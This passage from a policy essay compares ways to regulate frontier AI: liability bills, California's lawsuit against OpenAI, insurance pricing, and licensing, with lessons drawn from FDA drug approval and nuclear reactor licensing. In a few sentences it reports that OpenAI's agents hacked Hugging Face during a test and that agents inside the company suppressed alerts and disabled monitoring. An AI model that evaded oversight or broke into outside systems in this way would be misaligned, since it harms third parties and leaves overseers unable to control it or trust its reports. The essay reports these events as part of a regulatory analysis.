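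That fits a case like Hugging Face's well, since the victim was not a customer and no user had asked for the attack. It may not help the victims of a criminal who deliberately used a model to harm them. Hashim and colleagues also report that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The bill would leave stronger state laws in place, so state courts and legislatures could keep trying other approaches.

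Other proposals differ mainly in whom they would let victims sue, and for what:

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems. In a summary on its website, the Senate Judiciary Committee explains that federal and state attorneys general and private parties could all sue over defective designs or missing warnings.
- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
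- A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute would let courts hold several companies in a model's supply chain jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them.
- Senators from both parties want to add criminal liability and to cover users as well as makers, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### California's suit against OpenAI

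California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested experimental technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

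Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's two main claims are that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights or safety of the community, and that its safety promises were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He is asking the court to do part of a regulator's work, whereas a victim would normally sue for compensation.

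OpenAI replies that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the break-in the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

A company is not necessarily excused because others in its industry have the same problem. In 1932 Judge Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losses in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied them. Hand wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. That was a negligence case, however, and California will have to prove nuisance and deception.

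By early December the suit was less than three weeks old, and no court had decided whether the allegations were true. A similar contested case in California lasted nineteen years. Santa Clara County sued manufacturers of lead paint in 2000, and other local governments joined it. They argued that the paint was a public nuisance, won at trial, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Rhode Island's Supreme Court had rejected the same argument in 2008. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but if the OpenAI case also took nineteen years, the final ruling would concern systems that nobody had used for well over a decade.

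The suit could still speed up learning because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, whereas METR's investigators could examine only the period OpenAI chose. But Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may respond by publishing less. If the case settles, the evidence could stay private unless the state insists on releasing it, as governments did in 1998 when tobacco companies agreed to put millions of internal documents online.

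At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to chatbot users, according to Boone. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

### What can insurers price before losses occur?

Insurance could make liability work faster, because a developer pays a premium every year, while a lawsuit may take ten years. But the insurer has to know roughly what to charge, which is possible for frequent, modest mistakes that happen independently, such as a customer-service chatbot promising the wrong refund. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. Their total losses will average $100 million a year and fall between $80 million and $120 million in about 95% of years.

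If all 10,000 businesses use one model and a single flaw would hit all of them at once, the insurer's average annual payout is still $100 million, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It therefore needs far more capital, and it learns very little about the next year from years without a claim.

The premium for insuring against a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. If five developers operate for four years without causing one, insurers have twenty company-years of data, and at the 95% confidence level each developer's yearly risk could still be as high as about 14%. For a $100 billion catastrophe, the fair premium for each developer could then be anywhere from almost nothing to about $14 billion a year.

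Insurers have responded cautiously. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the real figure was much lower.

An insurer that can't reliably price a catastrophe can still inspect a developer, compare the developer's security with its rivals', and charge more if staff ignored a near miss. Unlike an auditor who is paid either way, the insurer loses money if it overlooks a danger, but only up to the policy's limit. An insurer that has sold $300 million of cover loses the same amount in a $300 million accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for precautions that matter only in the larger accident.

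## Does licensing lock in early mistakes?

Licensing is the only one of the five mechanisms that takes the decision to release a model away from the developer. Disclosure and audits may warn of an irreversible harm, liability may deter it, and an insurer can charge a reckless developer more, but none of these can stop a release. If a model's weights could help someone make a pandemic virus, a refusal is useful only before the developer publishes them.

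When the evidence is unclear, licensing also keeps a product off the market until somebody shows that it is acceptable, whereas a product that an agency has to ban stays on sale in the meantime. Keeping products off the market by default prevents some disasters, but it can also hide the agency's mistakes, because a product that never reaches the market produces little evidence that the refusal was wrong.

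### Visible and invisible victims

Suppose a product has a probability *p* of being harmful. If it is harmful, approving it does damage *H*, and if it is safe, approving it brings a benefit *B*. Approval is worthwhile when

*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the benefit *B* and the harm *H* are equal, an agency should approve anything with less than a 50% chance of being harmful. But if officials feel only a tenth of the loss from holding back a good product, they will act as if the benefit were 0.1*B* and refuse anything with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful.

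Officials have good reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. People harmed by an approved drug can be identified, and they have doctors and lawyers. Patients who die during a delay die of the disease they already had, and few of their families learn that a treatment was waiting for approval. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, and that hearings about drugs it had approved were too frequent to count.

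The bias gets weaker when the people who are waiting organise. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA approved drugs faster when patients' groups were richer and newspapers covered the disease more. The agency is also not too strict about every disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard of proof would do patients the least harm. They would accept a 24% chance that a useless drug passes its trials for pancreatic cancer, but only about 1% for prostate cancer. The usual standard is 2.5%.

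### Drug approval after thalidomide

Since 1938, American companies have had to show that new drugs are safe. Congress passed the law a year after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. Under that law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it was causing severe birth defects. About 10,000 children were born with them worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

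In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, gave the FDA control over human trials and required companies to prove that a drug works. Control over trials might have protected some of those 17 children. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have protected them, since thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it probably added more to the cost of developing a drug than the other two changes.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the damage in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman's model, based largely on the size of the market, predicted no such fall. He estimated that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases would, and found little sign that the amendments had kept useless drugs off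 the market.

There are three main objections to this estimate:

- The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, so the amendments cannot explain the whole decline.
- Drugs differ greatly in value. FDA officials argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly steady and that most of the missing ones were minor variations.
- Useless drugs were common. Congress had also told the FDA to check the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

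A comparison with Britain deals with some of these problems. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Discovery was evidently getting harder in both countries for reasons other than American law, but the larger fall in the United States suggests that the amendments roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. The true effect may be larger, because Britain introduced its own, looser safety reviews in 1964.

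Patients also waited longer for the drugs that did appear. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, called this the "drug lag" and estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain from 1970, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Britain largely withdrew practolol in 1975 because it had damaged some patients' eyes, so the delay spared Americans that harm. But similar drugs turned out to save many people after heart attacks, and the delay also denied Americans that benefit until the FDA approved the first of them for that purpose in 1981.

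The main repair came in 1992, thirty years after the amendments. Drug companies agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency promised to meet deadlines. The typical approval time for a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found more safety problems in drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline.

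Also in 1992, after protests by people with AIDS, the FDA created accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, but must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The approval doesn't lapse if the trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirming trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023. By then, Congress had given the agency a faster procedure for withdrawals and the power to require that the confirming trial start before approval.

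Approval can also be too lenient, and the FDA was slow to correct that mistake as well. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Until 2007 the FDA had far less power over a drug after approval than before, and could not order a company to change an approved drug's label or run a new safety study.

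### Did licensing kill nuclear power?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in 1975, authorised no new construction between 1978 and 2012. It had almost nothing to approve, because utilities ordered no reactors for about three decades after 1978. It did license dozens of reactors already under construction. The gap in authorisations therefore does not prove that licensing destroyed the industry, as critics often claim.

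Reactor orders collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Electricity demand had been growing about 7% a year, but it grew less than half as fast after the 1973 oil crisis. High interest rates hurt reactors more than other power stations, because a utility borrows for years before a reactor earns anything.

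Regulation did raise the cost of building nuclear reactors. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs, excluding interest and adjusted for inflation, roughly tripled for reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1972 and completed before Three Mile Island. Safety requirements multiplied in those years, and some took effect while plants were half built, so workers had to tear out and replace what they had just installed. The physicist Bernard Cohen (1990) blamed such changes for a fourfold rise in costs beyond inflation.

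Other researchers attribute less of the cost increase to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of that spending was a response to safety rules, but some was due to poor management and falling productivity. Lovering and colleagues also found, using figures from South Korea's state utility, that costs fell there even though the country licenses reactors too. South Korea built the same few designs repeatedly, and its rules changed less during construction.

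Under the old American procedure, a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, so it could spend billions before learning whether it could open the plant. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion. Local officials decided that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. The federal licensing authority, the NRC, granted a full licence in 1989, but by then the utility had agreed with New York State to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

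Congress confirmed in 1992 that a single licence could cover both building and operating a reactor. The first utility to get one, in 2012, built two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. They opened seven years late and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The owners of two reactors in South Carolina also had a combined licence, but abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The combined licence removed one risk but did not make reactors cheap.

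Licensing more clearly locked in a *design*. The NRC wrote its detailed rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to argue for exemptions one by one. In 2019 Congress gave the commission until the end of 2027 to write rules for any design. In a 2024 law, Congress told it not to limit nuclear power's benefits unnecessarily, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. A month later he dismissed one of its commissioners, so the reforms that are making the NRC faster may also be making it less independent.

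The NRC has also tried to stop changing its requirements for finished plants. Since 1988, most new requirements for an existing reactor have had to improve safety substantially, and by enough to justify the cost. This gives owners the stability they lacked in the 1970s, but it also makes a lenient early decision harder to tighten.

### From the 2023 proposals to Executive Order 14409

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. The paper *Frontier AI Regulation* soon listed licensing as one of several options, and Toner says policy specialists worried about existential risk made it their standard recommendation for months. But participants in workshops Toner co-organised that August concluded that licensing was unworkable, at least for now. One obvious difficulty was that a licence requires a test an applicant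 can fail, and nobody had a reliable test for catastrophic risk.

The U.S. Congress kept returning to the idea of licensing. A 2024 Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 Senate bill would have had the government test advanced systems first, then use the results to recommend standards, certification and licensing rules. This order is sensible if nothing irreversible happens during testing.

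*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, explicitly rules out a mandatory licence before release. The order sets up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model scores above a classified threshold, the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. Participation is voluntary.

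The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No expert outside the agency can catch a mistake, and the order has no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they checked.

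In practice, the government has been doing something close to licensing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it more widely in July, after the administration gave what Axios called "the green light". The Center for American Progress concludes that government approval of frontier models is now an established practice. Mills adds that the Commerce Department required export licences for two of Anthropic's models in June, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards.

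An informal system like this can change quickly, but its mistakes are hard to correct. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the government can hardly refuse a voluntary request, and it has no formal decision to appeal. Outsiders do not know what evidence would have led to a different answer. Policy can also change abruptly. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that less than three months before June's change of course, the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules.

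### Who should be able to say no?

By September, senators led by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating legislation that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. According to Stan, the draft would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let companies challenge the government's decisions in federal court. The senators had not settled how strong the blocking power would be or who would run the tests. In a letter published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups asked them to let the government rather than the companies set binding standards, and to make independent audits compulsory.

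Companies have proposed weaker versions. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a model, and the company could release it if the assessment deadline passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on the testing agency's staff and tools. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are roughly five frontier developers to test.

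TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A high threshold protects developers from officials who count only accidents as errors. But officials would have to estimate the damage from a model that nobody has released, so the threshold's effect depends heavily on how strong their evidence must be.

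In the first days of December, Congress had three more detailed proposals to consider. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, a day after the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their draft. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which dates from July. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

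| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer needs before release | Approval | A model that meets government standards | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
| How the government can stop a model | By withholding approval | By an order from the Commerce Secretary | By using a power to block dangerous models |

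Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system, in which a model stays off the market unless the agency approves it, so an understaffed agency would delay good models. Under the other two proposals, officials have to act to stop a dangerous model, so an understaffed agency enforcing FRONTIER would miss some.

The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use as well as public release, which matters because a company may rely on a model for months before selling it. But a test before deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Resident evaluators might have noticed the warnings, but people who work inside a company for years can come to share its outlook. The NRC, which also stations inspectors at every nuclear plant, moves them after seven years at most.

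How easily officials could update the standards depends on who writes them. Under the SAFE AI Act the government would set them, and Rep. Sara Jacobs's office says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". FRONTIER's July version left the requirements for safety frameworks and verifiers to regulations from a new under secretary. Those requirements could then change without a new statute, but the under secretary would need staff. A critic pointed out in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* that the bill created the post only through one line in its definitions.

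The July version did include two useful checks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An emergency order required a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and GAO would report every year. A court can review a written finding, and later officials can check whether its prediction was right.

The Commerce Secretary's power under the SAFE AI Act to halt a model by emergency order would start almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would begin after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. In 18 months, the training compute needed for a given capability falls about fourfold on Tadepalli's estimate and about thirtyfold on Epoch AI's. Yet an agency that started licensing before it had hired evaluators or written standards would be guessing. A better schedule might apply the testing duties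 to the handful of leading developers within a few months and give everyone else 18 months.

None of this is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any unfinished bill would then have to be reintroduced.

### A limit on the speed of progress

The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

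The idea follows the summer's debate about pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when a jurisdiction develops AI above a specified level of capability. They argue that American limits would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

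In principle this rule is very easy to correct. CAISI could loosen the limit as evidence of safety came in, like the adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, and would not need to approve each product. But there is no agreed unit for measuring growth in capabilities. Companies could choose to be measured on benchmarks where they improve slowly, and a limit on training compute would go out of date, as compute thresholds do.

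A growth limit could also preserve the ranking of companies. If every developer may double its capability score once a year, a company that starts at half the leader's level can never catch up by growing faster. The same absolute ceiling for everyone would let it catch up. The choice between the two could affect competition for years, even if officials adjusted the numbers often.

### How to make a licence correctable

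When a licence expires, someone has to review the evidence again. The EU's conditional approval for a medicine lasts one year, and the company must apply for renewal with whatever it has learned. Under such a rule, Makena's maker would have had to defend the drug soon after the failed trial. A licence for a hosted AI model could last a year, or until the developer changed the model substantially. The *requirement* to have a licence should also expire in some cases. If an agency had approved every model of a certain kind for two years and found no serious problems, the law could exempt that kind unless the agency gave reasons to keep reviewing it.

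Staged approval lets the agency learn while few people are exposed. An American drug company can usually begin testing on people 30 days after filing its plan unless the FDA objects, but it cannot sell the drug without explicit approval. AI licensing could work the same way. If officials missed their deadline, a developer could go ahead with a small trial or a hosted service, which it can withdraw, but it could not publish the model's weights until they approved. Delays at the agency would then not block ordinary products or allow an irreversible release by default.

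Developers also need a way to appeal. The Senate draft sends appeals to federal courts, which are independent, but if a case took two years, the model would be obsolete by the time the court ruled. A technical panel could decide within a month, with courts available afterwards. If only developers could appeal, the process would correct only decisions that were too strict, so outside researchers with new evidence of danger should also be able to ask the panel to reconsider an approval.

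Neither side can argue well unless regulators explain their decisions publicly. For decades the FDA kept most of its rejection letters confidential. Lurie and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of them with the companies' own announcements, which mentioned only about one in seven of the problems the FDA had raised. Rivals could repeat the same mistake, and investors could not tell a safety problem from missing paperwork. The FDA began publishing large numbers of these letters in 2025. An AI agency could withhold details that would help an attacker and still publish its decision, the kind of test it relied on, and how long the review took.

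The agency should be able to recall a model on evidence that would have been enough to refuse approval. Otherwise it may delay every doubtful case because a mistaken approval would be hard to undo. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order should expire within weeks unless officials justify it, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model.

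Refusals need the same follow-up. Wardell found the drug lag by looking at what British patients were already taking, and AI officials could make a similar comparison. An agency that had blocked a hosted model could watch what happened when a comparable open-weight model appeared elsewhere, probably within months. If the open-weight model had done no unusual harm after a year of wide use, the agency would have evidence that its standard was too strict, and the law could require it to reopen the case.
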